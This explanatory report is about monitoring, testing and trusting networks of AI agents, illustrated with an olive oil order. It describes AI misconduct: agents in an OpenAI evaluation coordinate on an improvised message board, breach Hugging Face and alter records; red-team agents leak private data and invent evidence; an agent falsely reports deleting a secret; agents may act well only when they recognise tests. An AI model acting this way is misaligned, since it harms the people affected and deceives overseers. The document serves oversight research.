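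The same problem arises between firms. If the shop, supplier, carrier and payment company each record 10% of orders, and choose them independently, only one order in 10,000 has a complete record. They could instead agree to choose by trace identifier, for example by keeping every order whose identifier ends in two zeros. Because the identifiers are random and use sixteen characters, this selects one order in 256, and all four firms keep the same ones without consulting each other about each order. The W3C format also includes a marker that the caller can set to show that it may be recording a request. The receiver doesn't have to follow it, since the receiver may be busier than the caller or may not trust the caller.

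Sampling whole traces covers fewer orders for the same number of steps. A hundred complete olive oil orders contain 1,400 steps, while 1,400 steps chosen at random from a large network would come from nearly 1,400 different orders. If a fault is visible in any single step of a bad order, the random sample of steps is more likely to reveal it. Sampling by trace also gives no advantage if the repeated order started a new trace. The chance of keeping both orders then falls back to 0.01%, and the firms would have to sample by customer or by delegated job instead.

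### Choosing the riskiest messages

Reviewers can find rare harm with less reading if they know roughly where to look. Suppose one message in 100,000 is harmful, and an automated rule flags 1% of all messages, including 80% of the harmful ones. One flagged message in 1,250 is then harmful. Reviewers would need to read about 3,750 flagged messages for a 95% chance of including a harmful one, compared with about 300,000 if they sampled from all messages.

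Reading flagged messages, however many, will never reveal the other 20% of harmful messages, which the rule didn't flag. Finding one of these at random is even harder than before, because only about one in 495,000 unflagged messages is harmful. A random sample would need nearly 1.5 million unflagged messages to have a 95% chance of including a harmful one.

A rule for choosing which records to keep can miss problems its designers weren't looking for. A common approach is to wait until a task ends and keep its records only if it failed or took unusually long. This would discard the records of an order placed twice if both orders succeeded and neither was slow. A rule that selected large orders would miss a supplier that overcharged every shop by a few pence. Anyone who learned the rule could also stay below its threshold.

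Reviewers who use a targeted rule to flag messages also need to sample some at random. A random sample will seldom catch the rarest harms, but it can reveal a common fault that the rule misses. It also gives an unbiased estimate of how often faults occur across the network, whereas an estimate based on flagged messages would be much too high.

### Summaries that hide individual users

Analysts who read samples of messages see people's private affairs. Software can instead read a large number of conversations and show analysts only the patterns.

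In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that lets analysts browse groups of similar conversations without reading the conversations themselves. A model records the topic and other features of each conversation, and software groups similar ones together. A model then writes a short description of each group that leaves out private details, and the system removes groups too small to protect the privacy of the people in them.

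Analyzing many conversations together can reveal harm that is spread across them. Anthropic reported finding a network of automated accounts that produced text to manipulate search rankings. The pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules, but no single conversation did, so a person reading them one at a time would probably have approved them all.

The protection for users also limits what the method can find. If the system removes groups of fewer than fifty conversations, a harm that occurs ten times in a million conversations may never appear. The analysts depend on a model to describe each group correctly. A provider can also summarise only the use of its own models. Provider A might see that many shops' agents had begun to repeat their orders, but not whether the suppliers' agents, which run on provider B's model, treated the repeats as new orders.

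### Searching public transcripts

People outside the AI companies, who can't sample private records, can still collect what users publish. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searches publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems for signs of deception and other worrying behaviour. The observatory has documented hundreds of incidents, according to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026).

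The search needs no permission from the companies whose models it concerns, so it is a useful check on what they choose to report. But it can't show how often such behaviour occurs, because nobody knows how many conversations users didn't share. People are more likely to post alarming conversations than dull ones, and a transcript can leave out the instructions that produced the behaviour. A rise in reports could mean that models are behaving worse, that more people are using them, or that the subject has become popular.

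Public transcripts also cover only what a user saw. The shop's owner could post a screenshot showing "40 cases ordered", but not the exchange between the supplier's agent and the carrier's. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts on security, intelligence and AI, conclude that open sources can complement private records but can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Much of the best evidence is in companies' internal logs. As more agents run on their owners' machines, outsiders will see even less.

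The experts agreed that an agent's output is more revealing than its timing, and particularly recommended looking for agents that do far more than a task requires. Activity at all hours is weaker evidence, because an agent can easily imitate human working hours.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Someone who has found a failed task and its trace still has to work out what went wrong. A failure often becomes visible at a later step than the one that caused it. If the restocking agent misreads the stock record, the number forty also appears in the supplier's offer, the lorry booking and the payment, even though the other agents made no mistakes.

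Researchers call the task of finding the cause of a failed run "failure attribution". *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines a step in a failed run as a decisive error if the task succeeds when the action at that step is corrected and the rest of the run unfolds from there. If several steps meet this test, the earliest is the one to find.

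*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, which uses failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems to test how well methods identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for identifying the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

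Results have improved a good deal since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) compares a new method with ten earlier ones. The new method works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur in different steps. A model then receives the selected steps in detail and a brief outline of the rest. An investigator could trace the number forty from the lorry booking back to the stock record in much the same way.

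The new method found the exact faulty step in up to 46.7% of the Who&When failures, more than any of the other methods. Better models explain only part of the progress since 2025. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log and asked it for the faulty step, it was right 28% of the time, compared with 46% when they gave it the selected steps and the outline.

Long traces remain difficult. With the model that gave the 46.7% result, the method found the exact step in 55% of traces in a Who&When set averaging about 9 steps, and in 29% in another averaging about 52. On LongRCA, which has 1,140 traces averaging 156 steps, it found the exact step in 23.6%. LongRCA was also harder because the model did not receive the correct answer to the original task, as it had in Who&When. Guessing would find the right step less than 1% of the time, so the method is useful for deciding where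 to look first. But its answer was within five steps of the right one only 36% of the time, which is far too unreliable for deciding which firm should pay for eighty cases of oil.

There is also some doubt about what these tests measure. In many of them, people or models judge whether a correction would have made the task succeed, without rerunning it. Who&When Pro avoids this problem because its makers know what caused each failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), they added one error to each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed.

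But an added error can leave clues that a natural one wouldn't. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs with added errors from an agent that plays text-based games. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped immediately after the added error. A program could therefore find the error by choosing the last step that contained any reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning said. Models trained on these runs scored nearly 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

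On another test, a simple program that looked at the words of one step at a time found 66% of added errors but only 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the added errors and 55% of the natural ones. Part of the difference may be because the two kinds of errors mostly came from different kinds of task. Still, Xu and Gao's results are a good reason to test any attribution tool on natural errors before relying on it.

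The definition fits the double order badly. The order would have come out right if the shop's agent hadn't resent its message, or if the supplier's agent had recognised the repeat. The rule of choosing the earliest step would assign the error to the shop's agent simply because it acted first. That makes scoring consistent, but it doesn't determine which firm should change its software.

### The July 2026 incident

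The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much people can reconstruct after an event, and how much effort that takes. It arose from an internal evaluation at OpenAI with some safeguards deliberately switched off, not from a public deployment, so it provides little evidence of how often agents in ordinary use behave this way. But it involved many agents sending messages that nobody had planned for, and investigators had to work out afterwards what the agents had done.

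OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes several earlier warning signs:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some agents going online without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and to the message board, and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
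- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The agents set up a new message board on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The two companies connected the breach to the agents only on 20 July, after another internal alert. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its investigation. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's server names. The companies had no shared trace identifier, so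 they had to rely on details that happened to appear in both sets of records.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response. The connection was harder to see at the time, since the people on call in June could not know which alert would matter. But missing data had little to do with the failure, because different people had seen the message board in May and June, and what they knew did not reach those who decided whether to continue.

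Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

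The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Even if each transcript had been only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person would have needed about 65,000 hours to read them all.

Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but some mistakes went unnoticed for a long time. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators found no case where it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would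 have noticed.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. The company set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the published account. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions the investigators had published earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the evaluation itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators did not accept payment, and they say that OpenAI's staff were helpful and that the account discloses any important removals.

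The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Agents had also altered some of the records.

The investigators combined targeted and random sampling to deal with gaps in the transcripts. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to leave out agents that used the message board but didn't attack anything. It later searched more broadly for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. To test whether the collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for each author's transcript. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

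This case was unusually favourable for reconstruction because one company had run all the agents, held most of the records, and wanted to know what had happened. In a network like the shop's, investigators would need the same cooperation from four firms, some of which might expect the findings to cost them money.

Random sampling during the evaluation might have revealed the problem much sooner. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 40,000, the 1,200 that eventually used the message board made up 3%, and a random sample of 100 complete transcripts would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs. In the first few hours, when only about 50 agents had joined the board, the chance would have been about 12%. Someone would also have had to read the transcripts while the agents were still running and understand what the messages meant.

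Software could have done some of that reading. OpenAI later ran the automated reviewer from its products on some of the transcripts and found it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But OpenAI already knew these runs were bad, so the result doesn't show how many harmless runs the reviewer would also have flagged. If it had flagged many, the staff on call would have had to decide which alerts to take seriously, as they did in June.

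## Learning from tests and simulations

Records show only what a network has already done. The shop could sample its orders for years without finding one that its agent sent twice, but it could also send the same order twice on purpose and learn in one evening how the supplier handles repeats. This is an example of probing by intervention, in which people do something to the network, or to a simulation of it, and study what follows. They can create rare situations instead of waiting for them, and because they know what they changed, they have better evidence of what caused the result.

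| Intervention | Question it answers | What it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Send known test cases through the live network | Does the network handle this case correctly today? | How does it handle cases that nobody thought to send? |
| Break one component on purpose | If this part fails, how far does the damage go? | How often does the part fail in ordinary use? |
| Hire people to attack the network | Can someone make it do this kind of harm? | How likely is a real attack, and is a network that survived the test safe? |
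| Simulate a market or society of agents | How do these agents behave under these rules, and what happens if the rules change? | Will the real network behave the same way? |

### Test orders

Tests are useful because the tester knows the right answer in advance. If a shop places a test order for one case at the listed price for delivery on Friday, any other quantity, price or date in the confirmation is a mistake, and simple software can detect it. By contrast, someone who reads sampled records has to work out what should have happened in each one.

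It is hard to test the real network without causing real trouble. A test order for forty cases would send out a lorry. The shop could order a single case and keep it, but this wouldn't reveal a fault that affects only bulk orders. It could also agree on a dummy product with the supplier, but the supplier's agent might treat that product differently from olive oil.

A run of successful tests, like a small random sample of records, is also weak evidence about rare faults. The shop would need about 300,000 successful test orders to rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, and even this assumes that test orders resemble real ones. Test orders are much more useful when the shop has a specific suspicion. If it suspects that the supplier's agent fills duplicate orders, it can deliberately repeat an order for oil, and a second shipment would confirm the suspicion.

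### Deliberate faults

Fault injection is the deliberate breaking of a component. Its best-known form, chaos engineering, grew out of tools that Netflix used to cause failures in its own live systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes this history and applies the idea to AI agents.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of AI agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, and in many of the runs they deliberately lost, delayed or altered a message between agents. The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed, although some might have failed without the fault.

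The silent failures matter most for oversight. Among 8,335 failures with complete records of what the system detected, 20.7% produced no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When part of a message's content was missing, the share was 76.2%. Software can detect that a message never arrived, but a message with a missing line may still look complete.

How the agents were connected mattered more than which model they ran on. Teams with a flat structure completed 53.0% of their tasks despite the faults, compared with about 3% for teams arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy. Nearly all of this advantage appeared when faults affected the handover of evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. The flat teams often had another route to the same information. When the fault came earlier, the three structures performed almost equally well, so a tester who disrupted only the earlier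 messages would have missed the difference.

These figures describe faults the researchers chose, so they do not estimate how often messages go wrong in ordinary use. The researchers could also rearrange their teams at will, which the shop cannot do with its supplier and carrier.

### A wrong delivery date

Suppose the four firms in the olive oil order agree to test what happens when the carrier's agent returns a wrong delivery date. The carrier has booked the lorry for Thursday, but test software changes the date to Tuesday in the carrier's confirmation, the tenth of the fourteen steps. The software doesn't change the lorry schedule, so the oil will still arrive on Thursday.

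1. The firms first run an identical order without the fault. If that order also goes wrong, the problem has another cause.
2. They run the order with the fault and confirm that the wrong date reached the supplier's agent. If the order failed before the tenth step, the test reveals nothing about dates.
3. They mark the altered message in the trace, so that they can follow the date from there and nobody later mistakes the test for a real fault. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that adds such marks.
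4. They agree in advance when to stop, for example if the shop is about to run out of oil.

One run might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 22:00 | The supplier's agent receives the date "Tuesday" |
| Monday 22:01 | The supplier's agent copies it into the order confirmation |
| Monday 22:02 | The shop's agent records the date and cancels a small stopgap order from another supplier |
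| Tuesday 17:00 | The shop's owner notices that no lorry has come |
| Tuesday 17:30 | The carrier's dispatcher finds the booking for Thursday |
| Wednesday 09:00 | The supplier and the shop finish correcting their records, and the shop places the stopgap order again |

The firms would measure how far the error travelled, who noticed it and how long recovery took. Here the wrong date reached two of the other three firms and changed one decision, the stopgap order. The payment company never received a date. No agent noticed the error, and the owner noticed it after 19 hours only because the oil had not arrived. Recovery was complete 16 hours later, 35 hours after the fault.

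Agents do not always respond the same way, so the firms would need to repeat the test, perhaps twenty times, and count how often each outcome occurred. They could also check whether their monitoring software can find a fault whose location they already know. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 traces for this kind of check, covering ten types of fault across five multi-agent systems.

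An obvious remedy is to have the shop's agent ask the carrier directly for the date, which would have exposed the mismatch within seconds. The firms should then test a second fault, in which the lorry schedule itself contains the wrong date, so that the supplier and the carrier give the shop the same wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues also found that a second source of information helped only if the fault had not affected it too.

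### Microsoft's test of more than 100 agents

Hostile testing, also called red-teaming, looks for harm that an attacker could cause. A single success is enough to show that a weakness exists.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports a hostile test of a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a human principal and ran on a version of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. A timer activated the agents every few minutes. They posted in a forum, voted on one another's posts, sent private messages, traded goods and made payments, and they had built up weeks of history before the test. The testers caused several kinds of harm:

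- One malicious message reached all six agents in a test group. Each disclosed its principal's private data and passed the message on. The message circulated for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls, billed to the principals, until the agents reached their limits on actions.
- A false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which made up supporting evidence. One agent wrote 108 of the comments.
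- Several agents disclosed private information after checking a request with other accounts, all of which the attacker controlled.
- An agent collected details of another principal's medical schedule and emergency contact and passed them to the attacker, who never contacted that principal or the agent holding the data.

The malicious message had a kp of 1, as defined earlier, because each agent sent it to one other agent and every recipient accepted it. It neither multiplied nor died out on its own, and a limit on actions was enough to stop it.

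The results support the claim that a network of sound agents can still be unsound. Microsoft Research says that nobody could reproduce these attacks by testing agents in isolation, and in the attack involving medical details, no single agent could see the whole exchange. But the test does not show how often such attacks would succeed. Some agents refused, and one objected that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft also ran the entire platform, so its researchers could follow messages in a way that no firm in the olive oil order could.

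Hostile tests also tend to cover only attacks that somebody has thought of. Microsoft researchers examined this problem in a follow-up, a simple negotiation over coffee beans. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, first had a GPT-5 model negotiate with a copy of itself 1,000 times, and neither side ever accepted a losing deal. They then gave the buyer strategies from a pool of about 30,000 that software had generated, many of them absurd, and the seller sometimes sold at a loss. A firm that had run only the ordinary negotiations would have had 1,000 good results and no hint of the weakness. (The same post says the malicious message in the earlier test spread through more than 100 agents, but the original account gives six.)

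### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller group of agents with more powerful tools. Six agents each had a virtual machine, an email account, long-term memory and access to a chat server. They could run commands and rewrite their own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper describes eleven cases, most of them failures, and five other attempts in which the agents did not do what the researchers expected.

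In one case, an agent tried to protect a stranger's secret by resetting its own email program, and lost access to its mail. It reported that the secret was gone, but the agent's owner could still see the email on the provider's website. Another agent refused a researcher's direct request for a Social Security number, then disclosed the whole email that contained it. A researcher told two agents to reply to each other, and nobody gave them a reason to stop. They continued for at least nine days, though the cost was small because they used only about 60,000 tokens.

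The false report about the secret is the most troubling of these for oversight. A log of only the agent's own reports would have shown a success. The owner learned that the report was false by looking at the mailbox, and a fault test should also measure its results by checking the system directly.

The agents resisted some attacks. They refused to forge an email's sender or alter stored messages, and one warned another that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to both. But agents could pass a test despite flawed reasoning. When a researcher claimed that an owner's accounts had been stolen, two agents rejected the story at once. When challenged, they sought confirmation from the owner's chat account, which was one of the accounts supposedly stolen. Each then treated the other's agreement as further support for rejecting the story.

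Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how common they are. The software was at an early stage and often broke, and people prompted most of the agents' actions. A failed attack is also poor evidence of safety, because several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded.

### A simulated market

A simulation can show how well a whole market works for its customers, which tests on a few agents cannot. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, ask about their services, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller had 33 and 99. The customers wanted either Mexican food or building work, and the researchers generated all the requests, menus and prices.

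They scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P,

where V is what the customer would pay to have the need met, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. They set V at twice the average price of the items. If a meal normally costs $10, V is $20. An agent that buys the right meal for $9 gains $11 for its customer, while one that pays $8 at a restaurant without the parking the customer asked for loses $8. Because the researchers had created every customer and business, they could also calculate the best total the market could achieve, which nobody can do for a real one.

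When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, some models came close to that total. With an ordinary search they did worse, but the leading models still beat a strategy of always choosing the cheapest business with the right items on its menu. Longer lists of search results usually reduced the customers' total gain. When the number of results rose from three to 100, the gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

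The agents also favoured whichever offer arrived first. They accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and Bansal and colleagues reported that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller in at least one case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

If the shop's agent had the same bias, a supplier could win its business by answering quickly instead of charging less. Each order would look reasonable, so the owner might never notice. The shop could program the harness to wait for three quotes before showing any to the model, and a simulation would be an easy way to test whether that helps. The study dates from October 2025, so its exact percentages are not reliable estimates for current agents.

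### When agents recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested and cut emissions only during tests. An AI agent could produce equally misleading results even if nobody programmed it to. Suppose agents mishandle 5% of the orders they take to be real and none of those they recognise as tests. If they recognise 80% of the tests, the testers will measure a failure rate of only 1%.

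Agents do sometimes suspect a test. One agent that Shapira and colleagues studied replied to a false story by suggesting that the researcher might be testing it, though this doesn't show that it would have believed the story otherwise. Agents can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, which can be dangerous because they may then see no reason to be careful. Anthropic describes four incidents in cybersecurity tests where Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

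The best response is to make tests hard to distinguish from ordinary work. The shop could resend a real past order with one detail changed, from its usual account and at its usual hour. An agent that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would then have to behave well on many real orders too. Fault tests have an advantage here because the supplier's agent in the example receives an ordinary-looking date in the middle of an ordinary order. Testers can also compare their results with a random sample of real orders. If real orders go wrong much more often than test orders, the tests are missing some kinds of failure.

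Tests of extreme cases are harder to disguise. An unguarded chance to steal a large sum looks like a test partly because such chances are rare in ordinary work.

### What simulations leave out

Bansal and colleagues point out that neither the agents nor the market in Magentic Marketplace had to learn from earlier purchases. A real supplier that overcharged the shop might lose a customer of ten years, and one that lost orders to faster rivals would speed up its own replies. A simulation that leaves out reputation and repeat business can therefore be too pessimistic. Simulations can also be too optimistic, because real networks contain old software, badly written instructions and people who intervene halfway through an order.

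But a simulation can be useful without being an accurate forecast. If waiting for three quotes improves results across several models, many sets of prices and different kinds of supplier, the shop has a fairly good reason to try it. If the benefit disappears whenever one particular assumption changes, the shop knows which fact to check in the real market. Before trusting a simulation about anything new, researchers can also check whether it reproduces something already known from records, such as how often shops change suppliers.

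### Tests that go out of date

The test itself changed Microsoft's network. After the attacks, one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This change was an improvement, but it happened without a software update. In *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers upgraded their agents' software during the two-week study. In the olive oil order, four firms and two model providers can each make changes without telling the others.

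Firms can respond by repeating their tests automatically, on a schedule and after every change they know about. If the shop tests its network once a week, a new fault will exist for an average of three and a half days before the next test, and in that time the shop will place about 100 of its 200 weekly orders. Firms also need to retest after changes other than new models. In the fault study by Zhou and colleagues, switching to the flat structure made between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs succeed, while changing the model did so for at most 4.5%. A new connection between firms may therefore be a better reason to retest than a new model.

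Repeated tests are good at catching known faults that return. They are less useful against new kinds of attack, so firms also need people who keep looking for new attacks.

### Permission to test

The shop may test its own agent and place orders with the supplier, but it needs permission to alter the carrier's messages or attack the payment company, and doing either without permission could be a crime. In all three major studies, the researchers controlled the systems they tested, so they did not face this problem.

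Tests of AI agents can endanger outsiders even when the firms involved have given full permission. In July 2026, agents in a cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, although the institute found no resulting real-world harm. The Hugging Face intrusion that month also began in an evaluation. Testers can reduce the danger by blocking internet access that a test doesn't need and by monitoring the agents closely enough to stop them at once.

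Each firm can learn a good deal on its own by introducing errors only into the messages that enter its own systems. The shop could change Thursday to Tuesday in the order confirmation after it arrives. It would learn whether its agent notices the wrong date and how long its staff take to recover, but not whether the supplier would have caught the error first.

The firms could test the whole order by writing permission for the test into their contracts or by connecting copies of their agents in a shared test environment. Copies would let the supplier take part without revealing its lowest price, but they might lack the long memories that shaped behaviour on Microsoft's platform. The Bank of England's SIMEX exercises, in which banks and other firms rehearse their response to the same disruption, are a partial model. Those exercises depend on an institution that can bring the firms together.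 Agents that find each other through a public directory may belong to firms with no common regulator and no contracts with one another, so it is unclear who could organise such a test.

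## When it is reasonable to rely on what one has not checked

No matter how often the four firms test their agents, nobody will have checked most of the shop's orders. The owner will rely on them anyway, much as people drive over bridges they have not inspected. Whether this is reasonable depends on their reasons, and some of the good reasons for relying on a bridge do not apply to agent networks.

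### Reliance, trust and warrant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Richard Holton's account, in which relying on something means planning on the supposition that it will happen. Reliance doesn't require certainty. A shop owner who clears a shelf for Thursday's delivery is relying on the carrier even if she has doubts.

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else. For Annette Baier, the difference is that someone who trusts can be betrayed, while someone who merely relies can only be disappointed, as when an alarm clock breaks.

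Whether people have a warrant for trust, meaning a good reason for it, is separate from whether they trust and whether what they trust proves reliable. They can trust a swindler without any good reason, and something they had an excellent reason to rely on can still fail.

| Example | Reliance or trust? | Possible warrant | How it could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge | Reliance | Engineers understand how it carries weight, and inspectors examine it | The inspectors miss a crack |
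| A doctor | Usually trust | Training, a licence and the opinion of other doctors | The doctor earns more by recommending surgery |
| A calculator | Reliance | Years of correct answers from a well-understood circuit | The number is too long for the display |
| A stranger's promise to repay £10 | Trust | Perhaps only that the stranger seems decent | The stranger never comes back |

The shop owner relies on the supplier's sales agent much as a driver relies on a bridge, though the owner may also trust the people who run the supplier. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine, but the owner needs a good reason to rely on the agent whether or not that reliance counts as trust.

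### Hardwig's argument from experts

The philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that much of what people know depends on experts whose reasons they cannot assess. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People believe far more than they could ever gather evidence for.
2. A person can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a belief, without understanding what those reasons are. A patient can find out that a cardiologist is well qualified without being able to read a heart scan.
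3. If this did not make the patient's belief rational, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.
4. It is therefore sometimes rational to defer to an expert instead of working out the answer oneself.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The physicists looked through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted, and one group's share of that analysis took about 60 person-years. Many contributors to such a paper do not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

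The main difficulty is identifying the experts. A patient who suspects a doctor is incompetent would usually need medical knowledge to confirm it. Hardwig suggests asking other experts, but admits that this only extends the layperson's dependence on experts. He also concedes that a layperson has no rational way to choose between the best experts when they disagree, and that it can be reasonable not to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer.

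Hardwig also held that an expert's word is a reason for belief but not evidence. This is a problem for his own example, because physicists take one another's word for much of their work and would then lack evidence for it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, proposes dropping Hardwig's claim about evidence and keeping his point that experts depend on one another.

Hardwig holds that a chain of deference is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. In the olive oil order, the shop's agent relies on the sales agent for the Thursday delivery date, and the sales agent relies on the carrier's agent. This works if the carrier's agent has read a correct schedule. But in the study of agent teams by Shekkizhar and colleagues, no agent ever checked another's factual claim against a source. The physicists did meet to argue about their methods before they published.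 The shop also has no expert on the whole order to defer to, because nobody has studied how these four agents behave together.

### Computational reliabilism

The owner could instead ask whether the process that produces the orders is reliable, even if nobody can explain it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this approach for computer simulations, which are epistemically opaque because they have far too many steps for a scientist to follow. They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's illustration, a good cup of espresso makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if it came by luck from a bad one.

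Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. It has four premises:

1. Nobody can check every step of a large computation.
2. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot follow that process.
3. People can show that a computation is reliable with evidence from outside it.
4. They also need reasons to think that this evidence is sound.

Goldman's theory does without the fourth premise. Durán and Formanek add it because scientists do ask whether their tests are any good.

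Durán and Formanek describe four sources of outside evidence. Scientists can verify that a program correctly solves its equations and validate its results against real measurements. They can build several models with different structures and see whether the results agree. They can look at the history of successes and failures, and they can ask experts, although Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak on its own. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies it to teams of people and AI, and adds that reliability gives only a defeasible reason, one that new evidence can overturn.

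One objection is that the checking never ends. A simulation with a faulty random-number generator can give worthless results, so someone has to test the generator, and that test may need testing too. Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer the question of where the chain stops.

A more important objection for the shop, raised in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), is that people can reach different verdicts on reliability depending on the level of detail at which they assess it. The restocking agent might get 99.9% of all orders right but only 80% of those it places in the week before Christmas. An owner deciding on 20 December whether to read the orders needs the second figure but may have only the first.

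Simulations are also an easier case than agent networks, because a laboratory can keep its program unchanged while it gathers evidence, but the shop cannot prevent changes to its supplier's agent.

Under both arguments, people can have a warrant without inspecting every step if they have evidence that the expert or the process is good. For an agent network, that evidence could come from a track record, an understanding of the mechanism, the other party's incentives, its reputation, or an institution that vouches for it.

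### What a clean record shows

Suppose n orders have all gone well. If each order fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, with 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting new operations with no deaths. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can conclude only that the death rate is probably below 3%.

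By the same rule, a million clean orders support a failure rate below three in a million, but at 200 orders a week the shop would need 96 years to collect that many. One year's 10,400 clean orders support a rate below about one in 3,500, which may be all the owner needs. If the owner can tolerate one bad order in a thousand, 3,000 clean orders are enough, and the shop can collect those in 15 weeks.

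An order counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure, so orders that nobody looked at add nothing to the record. If staff notice only half of the bad orders, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

The orders also have to be independent. A thousand shops could reach a million orders in five weeks by pooling their records. But if they all use the same model, a fault that appears only when the clocks change would affect them all on the same night, and the pooled record might not include such a night.

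The rule limits how often failures happen, but not how much they cost. Three failures in a million orders, at £1 million each, would cost an average of £3 per order.

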